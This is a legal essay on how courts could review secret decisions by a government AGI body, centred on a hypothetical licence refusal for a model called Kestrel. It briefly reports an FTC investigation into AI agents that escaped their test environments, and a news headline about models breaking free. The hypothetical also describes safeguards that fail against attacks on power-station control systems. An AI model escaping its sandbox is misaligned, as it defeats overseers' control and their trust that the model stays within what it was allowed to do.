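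Meredith Fuchs, then general counsel of the National Security Archive, a private research group that sues for government records, took the opposite side in *Judging Secrets* (2006). She argued that courts have both the duty and the means to prevent unnecessary secrecy, and that excessive deference leaves officials with little reason to be careful. Judges can read documents privately, demand detailed explanations and appoint outside experts, but FOIA judges who give "substantial weight" to officials' predictions seldom do. Her article is mainly about whether the public may see a document, so it does not directly show that judges can assess military risk, though the objection that judges lack competence is similar in both settings.

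*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the standard warning against trusting the executive's facts. The Supreme Court accepted the Army's judgment that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast during the war. Government lawyers knew that other agencies had contradicted important parts of the Army's account, including its claims about signals to enemy ships, but did not tell the justices plainly. After researchers found the records showing this, a federal judge set aside Fred Korematsu's conviction in the 1980s. The government had better information than the Court, as Posner and Vermeule would predict, but did not fully share it.

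Robert Chesney's *National Security Fact Deference* (2009) offers a more useful approach than always trusting or always distrusting the executive. He takes seriously the claim that officials may be more accurate than judges, but thinks a judge should examine it in each case. She can ask whether the officials had information or expertise she lacks, and whether they used it to reach the decision. A finding by analysts who had studied the evidence for months would deserve more weight than a conclusion an official reached first and then asked others to justify.

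The Anthropic litigation shows both the appeal and the difficulty of that test. Michael, who ran the Pentagon's research office, knew more than any judge about what the military needed, but Anthropic knew more than he did about who could change an installed model. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, argues that the case shows why courts must separate genuine security judgments from pretexts. Yet an official can have both real expertise and a bad motive, and the two courts drew different conclusions about motive from largely the same events.

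An AGI body might have a better claim to deference than the Pentagon did if its own engineers ran the tests and wrote the findings. But it might also be predicting the behaviour of systems so new that nobody had a record of predicting them correctly. A judge could ask how often the body's earlier warnings had come true. She could also check, without understanding machine learning, whether its engineers had been consulted and whether they had objected to the decision.

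Judges seem incompetent in these cases partly because they hear only one side. Federal judges with no scientific training regularly decide disputes about drugs and patents, and they can do so because each party's experts expose the weak points in the other's case. When the evidence is secret, the judge loses that help. The less chance a company has had to answer the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine it, especially when the dispute is about a past event the company could have explained.

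## Whether an AGI body could be taken to court

A judge can examine a secret file only in a case that the court has the power to decide. In a challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the defendant must be an agency that has made a final decision. Congress must not have barred the suit or left the decision wholly to an official, and the decision must have harmed the challenger in a way that a court can remedy. The people who design an AGI body could prevent review by ensuring that any one of these requirements is not met, without mentioning secrecy.

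### A decision by the President

For the 1990 census, the Commerce Department counted federal employees posted overseas, most of them in the military, as residents of their home states. Massachusetts lost a seat in the House of Representatives to Washington State as a result, and sued. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act does not mention him, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would not assume that Congress meant to cover him without saying so. The state could not use the Act against the commerce secretary either, because he had only reported figures that the President could still change. O'Connor still considered the state's constitutional argument, but rejected it.

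A company's right to challenge an AGI body might depend on whether Congress let the body shut down AI systems itself or only recommend shutdowns to the President. A shutdown by the body would be a final agency decision, which the company could challenge. If the body only made a recommendation, the company would have no agency decision to challenge, even if the recommendation contained all the reasoning. The company could sue the officials who carried out the President's order, as steelmakers did in 1952 after President Harry Truman seized their mills. But it would probably have to argue that the President had no power to give the order, not that he had reasoned badly.

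The government might instead pay a private laboratory to build AGI. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA did not cover a federally funded research group's data if the government had never obtained the data. Reports that the laboratory sent to a federal department would still be agency records.

### Units inside the White House

FOIA covers parts of the Executive Office of the President, but not the President's personal staff or units that only advise and assist him. The leading case on this distinction is *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), about a task force on reducing regulation that President Ronald Reagan set up under Vice President George Bush. The D.C. Circuit asked how closely the group worked with the President, what power he had given it, and whether it had a structure of its own. The members were mostly cabinet officers with their own departments to run, and the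 task force had no separate staff. The court held, over one judge's dissent, that FOIA did not apply to the task force.

The DOGE Service, a cost-cutting unit that President Trump placed in his executive office in January 2025, was a harder case. That February, government lawyers argued that DOGE was an agency under a law that let it lend staff to departments, but not under FOIA or the APA. Judge John Bates said this made DOGE a "Goldilocks entity", an agency only when that was convenient. In March another Washington judge, Christopher Cooper, found that FOIA probably covered DOGE, because it seemed to be cutting staff and spending across the government on its own authority. He later let the watchdog group that had sued collect evidence about how DOGE worked.

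The Supreme Court blocked his order in June 2025 and told the appeals court to narrow it. The justices did not decide whether DOGE was an agency, but they wrote that the answer could not depend on its ability to persuade others. They also told judges to be cautious about demanding internal White House communications. An AGI unit in the White House could benefit from both points. It might effectively choose which systems companies could release by giving advice that departments always followed, but a requester would find it hard to prove that the advice was really an order.

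### Laws that limit review

Congress can exempt an agency's decisions from the APA, as it did for export controls in 2018. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, most decisions under the export control law are exempt from the APA's rules on procedure and judicial review. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used that law to issue a rule requiring licences to export the most advanced AI models. In May it said it would rescind the rule. A company that was refused such a licence could not have argued in court that the refusal was arbitrary. It could still have requested the file under FOIA, which the exemption does not affect.

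Companies may also argue that an agency has acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its legal powers. A textile company from Xinjiang made this argument after the Commerce Department restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labour. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit confirmed that the company could not rely on the APA and required it to show a clear violation of a specific command in the statute. The court thought the company was unlikely to succeed. A company challenging an AGI body with broad powers could lose in the same way, even if the body's reasoning was poor.

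Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, one of the supply-chain laws used against Anthropic, if the Pentagon uses the section to restrict disclosure, no federal court may review what it does "under such authority". Read broadly, this would let officials avoid review of a supplier's exclusion by keeping their reasons secret. Courts normally presume that Congress wants review unless it clearly says otherwise, which favours Lawfare's narrower reading. Judge Lin decided Anthropic's challenge under this statute, but the company already had the Pentagon's reasons in that case.

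The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 offers a better model for an AGI body. Section 181 applies the APA to nuclear licensing even when a case involves secret information. It requires the regulator to write separate procedures that protect the secrets with "minimum impairment" of the rights the parties would otherwise have.

Nuclear law, however, restricts who may sue. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither Texas nor a local landowning company could challenge a licence to store nuclear waste, because neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding. Texas had only sent comments, and the Commission had refused to let the company join. If Congress applied the same rule to an AGI body, that body could limit future lawsuits by deciding who took part in its hearings, though a court could review each refusal.

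### Decisions an official "deems" advisable

In 1982 a CIA electronics technician, known in court as John Doe, told a security officer that he was gay. The agency dismissed him as a security risk without explaining why. The National Security Act of 1947 let the director dismiss any employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. Doe sued under the APA, which bars review of decisions that the law commits to agency discretion.

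In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), Chief Justice William Rehnquist held that this exception blocked Doe's ordinary APA claims. The statute required only that the director deem the dismissal advisable, not that it actually be advisable, so a judge had no standard to apply. But Rehnquist let Doe's constitutional claims proceed, because Congress had not clearly barred them and a law that did so would raise a serious constitutional question. He thought the trial judge could control the exchange of evidence to protect the CIA's secrets. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, complained that the United States would have the world's only secret intelligence agency that had to go to court over dismissing its agents. Doe lost his remaining claims in 1993.

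If Congress let an AGI body's director revoke a licence whenever she "deems" it advisable, government lawyers would cite *Webster*. Their case would be weaker than the CIA's, because Rehnquist also relied on the CIA's special need for trustworthy staff. A statute that listed what the director must consider would give a judge a standard to apply. Even under the broadest wording, a company could probably claim that the director had punished it for its speech or taken its property without due process. That matters when the record is secret, because a judge may have to read the director's reasons to decide whether she was punishing a critic.

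The opposite presumption applies when an agency declines to act. Death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs for lethal injections, and it refused. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts must presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce the law, unless Congress has supplied guidelines for the agency to follow. Someone who sued an AGI body for ignoring a dangerous laboratory would face that presumption.

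### Harm that nobody can prove

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad. They called and emailed people for work whom the government was likely to watch, and some had begun flying overseas to meet them instead. The Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that future harm must be "certainly impending", and that they were guessing about whom the government would target and under which law. He added that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they could not prove.

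Alito rejected the idea that the government could tell the judge privately whether it had intercepted the plaintiffs' messages. He reasoned that a terrorist could then learn whether he was under surveillance by suing and seeing whether the case continued. Alito was also untroubled by the possibility that nobody would have standing, and noted that the government had to notify people before using evidence from the surveillance against them. But prosecutors had not been notifying defendants about surveillance under this law, and began to do so only later that year.

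A leak can give plaintiffs the evidence they need to show standing. In June 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed a secret court order for the phone records of a Verizon subsidiary's customers, who included the ACLU. The Second Circuit held in 2015 that the ACLU had standing and that Congress had not authorised the phone records programme. But in 2021 the Fourth Circuit dismissed a suit over internet surveillance by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, because of state secrets, even though it accepted that the foundation had enough evidence of surveillance to continue on standing.

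A company whose licence an AGI body revoked would have no difficulty establishing standing. Standing would be a serious obstacle for someone who suspected that the body had trained its system on his private messages, or that a secret AI assessment had cost him a job. People who feared that the system might one day cause a catastrophe would probably find standing even harder to establish. The D.C. Circuit has required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm, and the evidence for either might be classified.

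### Four possible challengers

The table applies these rules to an AGI body that Congress has created and allowed to decide licences itself. The results are inferences, because no court has decided such a case.

| Challenger | Decision by an agency | Limits on review | Standing and knowledge | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company refused a licence | Yes, the refusal | An exemption like the export law's would remove the APA claim; a first-time applicant may have no due process right | Clear harm; knows about the refusal but perhaps not the reasons | Best placed of the four |
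| Dismissed employee | Yes, the dismissal | "Deems" wording could leave only constitutional claims; *Egan* protects decisions on clearances; *Totten* bars suits over secret spying agreements | Clear harm; knows about the dismissal | May get a hearing on a constitutional claim |
| Rival firm | Yes, if the body licensed a competitor; a failure to act against one is much harder to challenge | Congress might allow only parties to the licensing proceeding to sue | Must show lost business or a similar harm; may never learn of a secret licence | Uncertain |
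| Member of the public | Perhaps, but usually a decision about someone else | The same party rule could apply | General fear is not enough, and the programme may be secret | Weak, except in a FOIA suit |

A FOIA suit is the public's easiest route into court, because any person whose request an agency refuses has standing to challenge the refusal.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and with Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum on Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group coordinates federal work on AI and reports to Trump and his chief of staff,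 Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members.

The task force has little legal substance. Trump created it in a social media post, without a budget or authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for its work, and commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Scott Kupor, the personnel director, suggests that the group may recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

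On these facts, the Super Intelligence Force looks much more like the task force in *Meyer* than the AGI body. It works closely with the President, its job is to coordinate and recommend, and its leaders also run other agencies. FOIA would probably not cover it. Under *Franklin*, a company could not use the APA to challenge advice that Trump could reject. That could change if the group began giving binding orders, which Judge Cooper thought DOGE was probably doing.

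The task force's members do have legal powers in their other jobs. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. If the FTC or the Pentagon took formal action on the task force's advice, a company could sue that agency. A journalist might also have more success requesting records from the members' own departments. White House papers fall under the Presidential Records Act, and the public cannot request them until five years after the President leaves office. The President can restrict access to some of them, including classified papers, for up to twelve years after leaving office.

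Informal pressure would be harder to challenge, because a company that changed its plans in response to a warning would have no order to take to court and no administrative record to request. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned AI companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Michael is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents, but the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

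Trump did not say what powers the group would have or describe any specific actions or oversight when he announced it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It is also unclear how much of its work is classified. Some secrecy is likely because an intelligence chief leads the group, but that does not mean all its records are secret.

The United States also has no licensing system for the task force to run. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their models. The order rules out mandatory licensing, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Congress could still require licences by statute. Under the order, the National Security Agency is to use a secret test to decide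 which models count as the most advanced, and will inform developers "as appropriate" (heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*). An AGI body might copy this arrangement. A developer might not know how the agency had classed its model. Even if it found out, a label that imposed no legal duty would probably not be a final decision that a court could review.

### Scholarship on courts and secret AI

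Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former White House lawyer, gives the fullest account of the wider problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The two boxes are the AI system, because even its users may not understand how it reached a result, and the national security agency that uses it, because outsiders cannot see what the agency does. Overseers face both obstacles. Deeks asks how the government can still obey the law, act competently, justify its decisions and answer for them. She does not expect courts to provide most of the oversight, since few cases reach them and judges defer heavily in those that do.

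The book is mainly about agencies that use AI for tasks such as intelligence analysis and choosing military targets, rather than a public authority that builds AGI or licenses companies. The two cases overlap if an AGI body relies on one AI system to test another. A judge could then read the whole classified record and find in it a test score that nobody in the government can fully explain. She could still ask how often the testing system had been wrong, much as she might ask about an official's earlier predictions.

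Deeks argued in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) that officials often write down their reasons for classified decisions, and that doing so disciplines them even if the public never reads them. This is a good argument for requiring an AGI body to record its reasons whether or not anyone can sue it. The argument is weaker where officials expect no independent reader, because they can then write whatever supports the choice they have already made.

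There is much less legal writing about a state-run AGI project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the leading efforts would concentrate power and remove some of the checks that rival laboratories place on one another. Although the essay is about strategy rather than law, it bears on standing because rivals and refused applicants are the challengers most likely to reach a judge, and a government monopoly would have neither. The remaining challengers would mostly be employees, contractors and people who suspected that the system had harmed them.

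In a 2023 Lawfare article, Deeks proposed regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI somewhat like covert action, which requires the President's written approval and notice to the congressional intelligence committees. Unlike a plaintiff, those committees could ask about a secret AGI system without first proving that it had harmed them. However, they could not order the AGI body to reinstate an employee or compensate someone its system had injured.

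## A worked review of an AGI body's classified decision

A congressional committee can question an AGI body in secret, but a court can cancel the body's decision. The case below follows one company's challenge from filing to remedy to show how much of such a decision a court could check. The company, the body and the facts are invented, but the rulings are real. Those rulings come mostly from disputes over sanctions, terrorist lists, visas and military suppliers, so applying them to an AI licence is inference.

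Larkfield, a California company, applies in May for permission to offer its new model, Kestrel, to the public. The statute entitles it to permission unless deployment would pose a serious danger. In July the AGI body sends Larkfield 600 unclassified pages and invites a written reply. In August it refuses. Its record has 4,000 pages, 3,400 of them classified, and contains three findings:

- Public test results show that Kestrel can break into the control systems of power stations without human help.
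- Intelligence shows that a foreign state is trying to steal the model.
- Secret government tests show that Kestrel's safeguards, which are supposed to make it refuse such work, fail.

In the refusal letter, the body adds that it would have approved a model this capable if its safeguards worked and it was safe from theft. In *BDPCS v. FCC* (2003), the D.C. Circuit explained that a court upholds a decision if any one of its grounds is valid, unless the agency would not have acted on that ground alone. The body has written that it would not have refused on the public tests alone, so the judge cannot do as the D.C. Circuit did with China Telecom and uphold the refusal on those tests without reading the classified pages.

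The secret tests also have a flaw that Larkfield doesn't know about. Testers ran them in February on version 4 of the safeguards. Larkfield installed version 5 in April and described it in its application, but no one at the body noticed that the tests covered the older version.

Larkfield sues under the APA. The refusal is a final agency decision that harms the company, so a court can hear the case. Larkfield's lawyers choose California over Washington because *Al Haramain* requires an agency there to consider giving a summary or admitting a cleared lawyer.

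### Three possible statutes

The rest depends partly on what Congress wrote about secrecy. It could have passed any of three laws:

- A silent statute does not mention classified evidence, which leaves the question to the APA and earlier rulings.
- An ex parte statute lets the body give classified material to the judge alone. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the Commerce Department's export-control office, works this way, and adds that it gives nobody a right to court review.
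- A disclosure statute requires an unclassified summary of each secret finding, and lets a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer read the evidence behind it.

No American statute on court review of licences seems to go as far as the disclosure statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hearing rules come fairly close, but they cover hearings before the Commission, not lawsuits against it. They let a party's representatives apply for access to secret evidence, and they require anyone who introduces such evidence to give the other parties an unclassified statement of its contents.

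### Assembling the record

The body first certifies the record: an official lists its contents and vouches that they are complete. Under *Overton Park* and section 706 of the APA, the record should include everything the body had before it. Courts presume that it does unless the challenger has good evidence otherwise, which Larkfield can hardly gather without being able to read the classified pages. The record may also omit internal disagreements, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that privileged papers about an agency's deliberations do not belong in it. The body could therefore leave out an email in which one of its engineers doubted the tests.

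A statute can shrink the record further. Section 1327, the supply-chain law that keeps classified evidence from suppliers, limits the record to information that the official "relied upon", according to govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*. Suppose a second team tested Kestrel in June and found that the safeguards held, but the director ignored its report. An *Overton Park* record would include the report because she had it, but a record limited to what she relied on would not. If Congress copied that wording into an ex parte statute, the body could omit the best evidence against its decision, and the judge would not know to ask for it.

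Next the body separates what it can release. It has already sent the unclassified documents, as *Hesai* requires in Washington. FOIA would also require it to release unclassified paragraphs from classified documents on request. The APA has no equivalent rule, and the leading cases do not settle whether an agency must go through a classified record line by line for a company that is suing it. One released line with the test dates would let Larkfield spot the flaw, but the body might reply that the dates are classified because they reveal its testing schedule.

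A summary could also reveal the flaw if it is specific enough. Larkfield would have nothing specific to answer if the summary read "government tests found the safeguards inadequate", but with "in February, testers defeated version 4 in 31 of 200 attempts", it would know exactly how to respond without learning how the testers did it.

*Al Haramain* does not specify what a summary must contain under the silent and ex parte statutes. The disclosure statute could include rules from CIPA, the law on classified information in criminal trials. The Congressional Research Service explains that a defendant is entitled to whatever details he needs to prepare for the closed hearing, and that the judge must rule in writing on each classified item. No court has decided how detailed a summary must be in a licensing case.

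### Who reads the secret pages

The judge must read the body's reasons before she can uphold them, as the D.C. Circuit held in *DJI*. The ex parte statute clearly allows her to. Under the silent statute, Larkfield can quote Judge Ginsburg's "main rule" from *Abourezk* against deciding cases on secret submissions, and the government can quote *Jifry*, which found an inherent power to read classified records. The government would probably win that argument, though *Jifry* does not bind a California judge.

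Larkfield then requests access for its lead lawyer, who still holds a Top Secret clearance from an earlier job. The body refuses. The reader must have a "need to know" as well as a clearance, and officials normally decide who needs to know.

Agencies have often kept lawyers out of classified material in civil cases, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. Trial judges have sometimes overruled them. In the lawsuit between Richard Horn and Franklin Huddle, the group reports, Judge Royce Lamberth held in 2009 that the parties' cleared lawyers had a need to know what their clients knew. Lamberth vacated that ruling after the parties settled. Judge Gladys Kessler reached a similar view when the Defense Intelligence Agency would not let a former employee, Anthony Shaffer, share classified information with his cleared lawyer, Mark Zaid. She found that Zaid could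 not represent Shaffer adequately without knowing what Shaffer and the government knew.

Larkfield's request goes further than either case. Horn and Shaffer already knew the secrets and wanted to discuss them with their lawyers, whereas Larkfield's lawyer wants to learn something her client has never seen. In February 2026 the Justice Department asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse an order restoring Zaid's own clearance, arguing that the Constitution leaves clearance decisions to the executive (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026)). *DJI* left the trial judge free to consider access but did not order it. No appeals court appears to have made an agency show its classified record to a company's lawyer in an ordinary APA case.

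The disclosure statute would settle the question unless a court held that it intruded on the president's powers. Judges could model the procedure on *Al-Tamir v. Biden*, a Guantánamo prisoner's case. The court's protective order for the most sensitive material in that case covers interpreters, support staff and anyone else who receives access, and the court keeps the power to enforce or change it. A similar order could cover Larkfield's engineer, who would be more useful than the lawyer because she would see at once that the testers had used version 4.

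### Testing each finding

Larkfield can fully contest the public tests. It might show that the testers gave Kestrel the control system's source code, which a real attacker would not have. The body's experts can reply, and the judge applies the usual *State Farm* test.

Larkfield can challenge the intelligence finding without having seen a single intelligence report. Kestrel is already on the company's servers, so a foreign state can try to steal it whether or not the public may use it, and Larkfield can argue that refusing deployment does nothing about theft. The body's lawyers reply that deployment would put copies of the model in dozens more data centres. That is a sensible reason, but under the Chenery rule the judge can accept it only if she finds it in the classified pages.

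She can also check whether the reports concern a different company or an earlier model. Intelligence analysts often state how confident they are, and a "low confidence" report would not justify a flat statement that a foreign state is trying to steal Kestrel. She could also reject unsourced accusations, as the D.C. Circuit did in Parhat's case. But if a report names a well-placed source, she cannot tell whether the source lied.

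The secret tests matter most, and the result depends on who reads them. The judge may or may not notice that page 2,910 mentions version 4 while the application describes version 5. She could order the body to state, for each finding, which version of the model its evidence concerns and when officials collected that evidence. She needs no technical knowledge to compare the answers with the application.

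The Anthropic litigation shows how much a judge can learn this way. In August 2026 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noticed that the Pentagon's supporting memorandum came one business day after Secretary Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. The secretary also had to decide that no milder measure would work, but the record contained only a bare statement that none would. A judge could find similar problems in a classified file. In Larkfield's case, the judge might ask whether the body had considered letting only vetted customers use Kestrel.

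Once the judge knows about the two versions, she holds that the body failed to consider an important part of the problem, without deciding whether version 5 works. If the government's lawyers argue that version 5 is no better, she cannot accept that argument, because the body never said so.

The table sets out what each side of the review can do under the three statutes.

| Finding | Silent statute | Ex parte statute | Disclosure statute | What nobody in court can settle |
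|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests show a dangerous capability | Larkfield can answer everything; the judge can test the reasoning with both sides' help | Same | Same | How much harm the capability would do in real use |
| Intelligence shows attempted theft | Larkfield can argue that refusal would not prevent theft; if the judge reads the reports, she can check that they exist and match the letter | Same for Larkfield; the judge may clearly read the reports | Larkfield can also answer a summary, and its lawyer can attack the dates and sourcing | Whether a secret source told the truth |
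| Secret tests show that safeguards fail | Larkfield can describe version 5 but does not know that the body tested version 4; if the judge reads the tests, she can compare versions | Same for Larkfield; the judge may clearly read the tests | Larkfield learns the version and date, and its engineer can question the method | Whether the tests predict how Kestrel would behave in public |

Larkfield could still lose under the disclosure statute. Its engineer might read the method and realise that it would defeat version 5 as well. She could not explain this to her colleagues, but the lawyer could advise Larkfield to drop the argument. The company would then have lost on evidence that someone on its side had examined.

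### The remedy

The government argues that any error was harmless. The choice of California now works against Larkfield, because *Al Haramain* is less favorable to challengers than *Hesai* on this point. But nine days after the D.C. Circuit decided *Hesai*, Lin quoted it in refusing to excuse the Pentagon's procedural errors. A California judge might do the same for Larkfield.

If Larkfield wins, the judge weighs the seriousness of the error against the disruption that cancelling the refusal would cause, then decides whether to cancel it or leave it in force for now. Lin cancelled the designation she reviewed because the Pentagon had exceeded what the statute allowed, and she distinguished the D.C. Circuit cases, in which judges had found only procedural faults. Larkfield gains little from either choice, because cancelling the refusal would only make its application pending again. A deadline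 would help it more, like the four months that the D.C. Circuit gave Hillary Clinton in 2012. The body could test version 5 within that time and refuse again for a better reason.

The judge must also explain a decision that rests partly on secrets. She can write a full classified opinion and publish a version with passages removed, as the D.C. Circuit did in Parhat. In the public version, she might say that the body's tests did not concern the safeguards in Larkfield's application, and quote the test report only in the classified one.

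If Larkfield loses on the secret evidence, its lawyers may have to appeal against reasons they have not read. Under section 1327, even the classified passages that the court cites would stay sealed, and the court must return the whole record to the government when the case ends. A disclosure statute should at least let the cleared lawyer read the sealed opinion. No ruling settles how much of its opinion a court may keep from a company when upholding a decision to refuse that company a licence.

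### If the government withholds the record from the judge

Suppose the head of the body instead claims the state secrets privilege over all 3,400 pages and will not show them even to the judge. Under *Reynolds*, the judge might uphold the claim without reading the pages, even though Larkfield badly needs the evidence.

Only the public tests would then remain in the case, and the refusal letter says they were not enough. On an ordinary reading of *Reynolds* and *Chenery*, the judge should send the decision back.

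The government would instead ask her to dismiss the case because its defence is secret. In *Fazaga*, the Supreme Court left open whether she must first judge that defence using the privileged material, a question described in Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026). *Molerio* would give her little basis for dismissal, because here she has seen none of that material.

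No court has chosen between those outcomes where an agency withholds its own reasons, and the three statutes might not settle the question. Section 1327 expressly preserves all of the government's existing privileges, so an ex parte statute with the same clause would let the body either show the judge its record or withhold it. After the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling in *Fazaga*, a disclosure statute would have to say clearly that it overrides the state secrets privilege.

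### What AI adds

So far the case could have concerned a chemical plant. AI adds four difficulties, and there is already some evidence about each.

The first is that reading the tests may require an expert, while the government keeps outside experts away. This is already happening under the voluntary testing programme that Executive Order 14409 created. The National Security Agency has a key role in the programme and wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director would not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House has also worked with AI companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers have criticised its approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

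Outsiders have learned little about the tests. Hale (2026) reported on September 3, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for details. By September 15 the group had received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". If the AGI body used such a framework, Larkfield might not know what counted as passing.

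Some secrecy about tests is reasonable even without a foreign threat. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, announced a platform in July 2026 that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). If developers could see the questions in advance, they could train their models to pass. But when the questions are secret, no outsider can repeat the test to check whether the government made a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results entirely on "institutional faith".

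A judge can get some help understanding the technology. Lin accepted a sworn statement from an Anthropic executive about how the company's models work, although it was not in the Pentagon's record. She used it as background, not to decide whether the Pentagon had chosen wisely. Larkfield could supply the same kind of background without seeing anything secret. The judge could also appoint her own cleared expert, though the government would control the expert's clearance.

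Second, AI models may write the body's analysis. There seem to be no rulings on this, and the closest ones are old. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over agents' fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence, though assistants may sift it first. In a 1941 ruling in the same dispute, it said that courts should not question the official about how he reached his decision. A director might therefore sign a 300-page analysis written by a model after reading only the first page, and Larkfield could rarely find out.

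When AI writes the analysis, a long, careful record is also no longer much evidence that officials thought carefully. Judges have relied on such clues, as Lin did with the Pentagon's four-page memorandum, but an official with a good language model could have produced 400 pages the same afternoon, with an answer to every obvious objection. The record's dates would still help a judge, as would the instructions officials gave the model. A statute should require the body to keep those instructions in the record, because the judge ought to know if officials asked the model to justify a refusal.

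The third difficulty is the size of the record. At three minutes a page, 3,400 pages take 170 hours, or more than four working weeks, and technical reports take longer. Judges may read classified material because of their office, but their law clerks need clearances, and they all have to read it somewhere secure. A security officer from the Justice Department, which also defends the body in court, helps arrange the clearances and the secure space. The Federal Judicial Center's *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, covers related procedures such as protective orders and ex parte presentations.

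The judge could ask an AI model to search the pages, but she could not put them into a commercial service. She would need a system approved for classified work, probably one supplied by the government. The model might even be the one that wrote the analysis. A simpler solution is to require the body to file a classified index linking every sentence of its reasons to the pages that support it. She could then check those pages closely and sample the rest. The index would not help her find evidence that the body had overlooked, which is another reason to admit a cleared engineer.

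Finally, the refusal takes effect long before the court rules. The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite Anthropic's challenge, which moved quickly compared with similar cases, but it still ruled almost seven months after the designation. It left the designation in force in the meantime, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some harm that money could not repair (Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

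Seven months could be much of Kestrel's commercial life. By then Larkfield might have a better model, and the government might argue that the lawsuit no longer mattered. *DJI* gives Larkfield some protection. The Pentagon published a new list while DJI's appeal was pending, but Garcia held that the case could continue, partly because the Pentagon might list DJI again for the same reasons. If the body was likely to use the same secret test on Larkfield's next model, the judge would have a similar reason to decide the case.

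Waiting can harm both sides. If the judge let Larkfield release Kestrel during the lawsuit and the body turned out to be right, she could not undo an attack on a power station, or recall the model if Larkfield had let people download it. The company would do better to ask for something narrower, such as giving a few vetted customers access that it could switch off, through its own servers.

### What the judge can and cannot establish

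At the end of the case, the judge can say what the body's reasons were when it refused permission and whether the law let it refuse for those reasons. She can also say whether the evidence it cited exists and whether its conclusions are consistent with that evidence and with one another, but not whether Kestrel is dangerous.

This is partly the ordinary limit of arbitrary-and-capricious review. The D.C. Circuit's judges argued about it in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol. Judge David Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for technically illiterate judges to review scientific evidence, and wanted courts to insist on good procedures instead. Judge Harold Leventhal answered that Congress had given judges this task, so they had to learn enough to do it. Secrecy weakens both approaches, because Bazelon's depended on open argument between experts, and a judge following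 Leventhal's would have to learn the subject mainly from the agency she was reviewing.

The body also produces most of the facts. *Executive Control of Official Facts and the Limits of Constitutional Accountability* (2026) notes that legal questions, such as whether a threat is imminent, often depend on data, models and intelligence assessments that the executive itself generates. The judge in Larkfield's case can catch the body relying on an old test. But if the body had tested version 5 badly and reported the results faithfully, the file would be consistent and she would probably uphold the refusal.

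### Does secret review deserve trust?

Critics could argue that such a ruling does harm. If the judge upholds the refusal, the body can announce that a federal court has examined its secret evidence and agreed. Few people would understand that she had checked only whether the evidence could support the conclusion. Without review, the public would at least know that nobody independent had examined the evidence. The FOIA figures lend this objection some support, because courts usually upheld secrecy even when the affidavits were poor.

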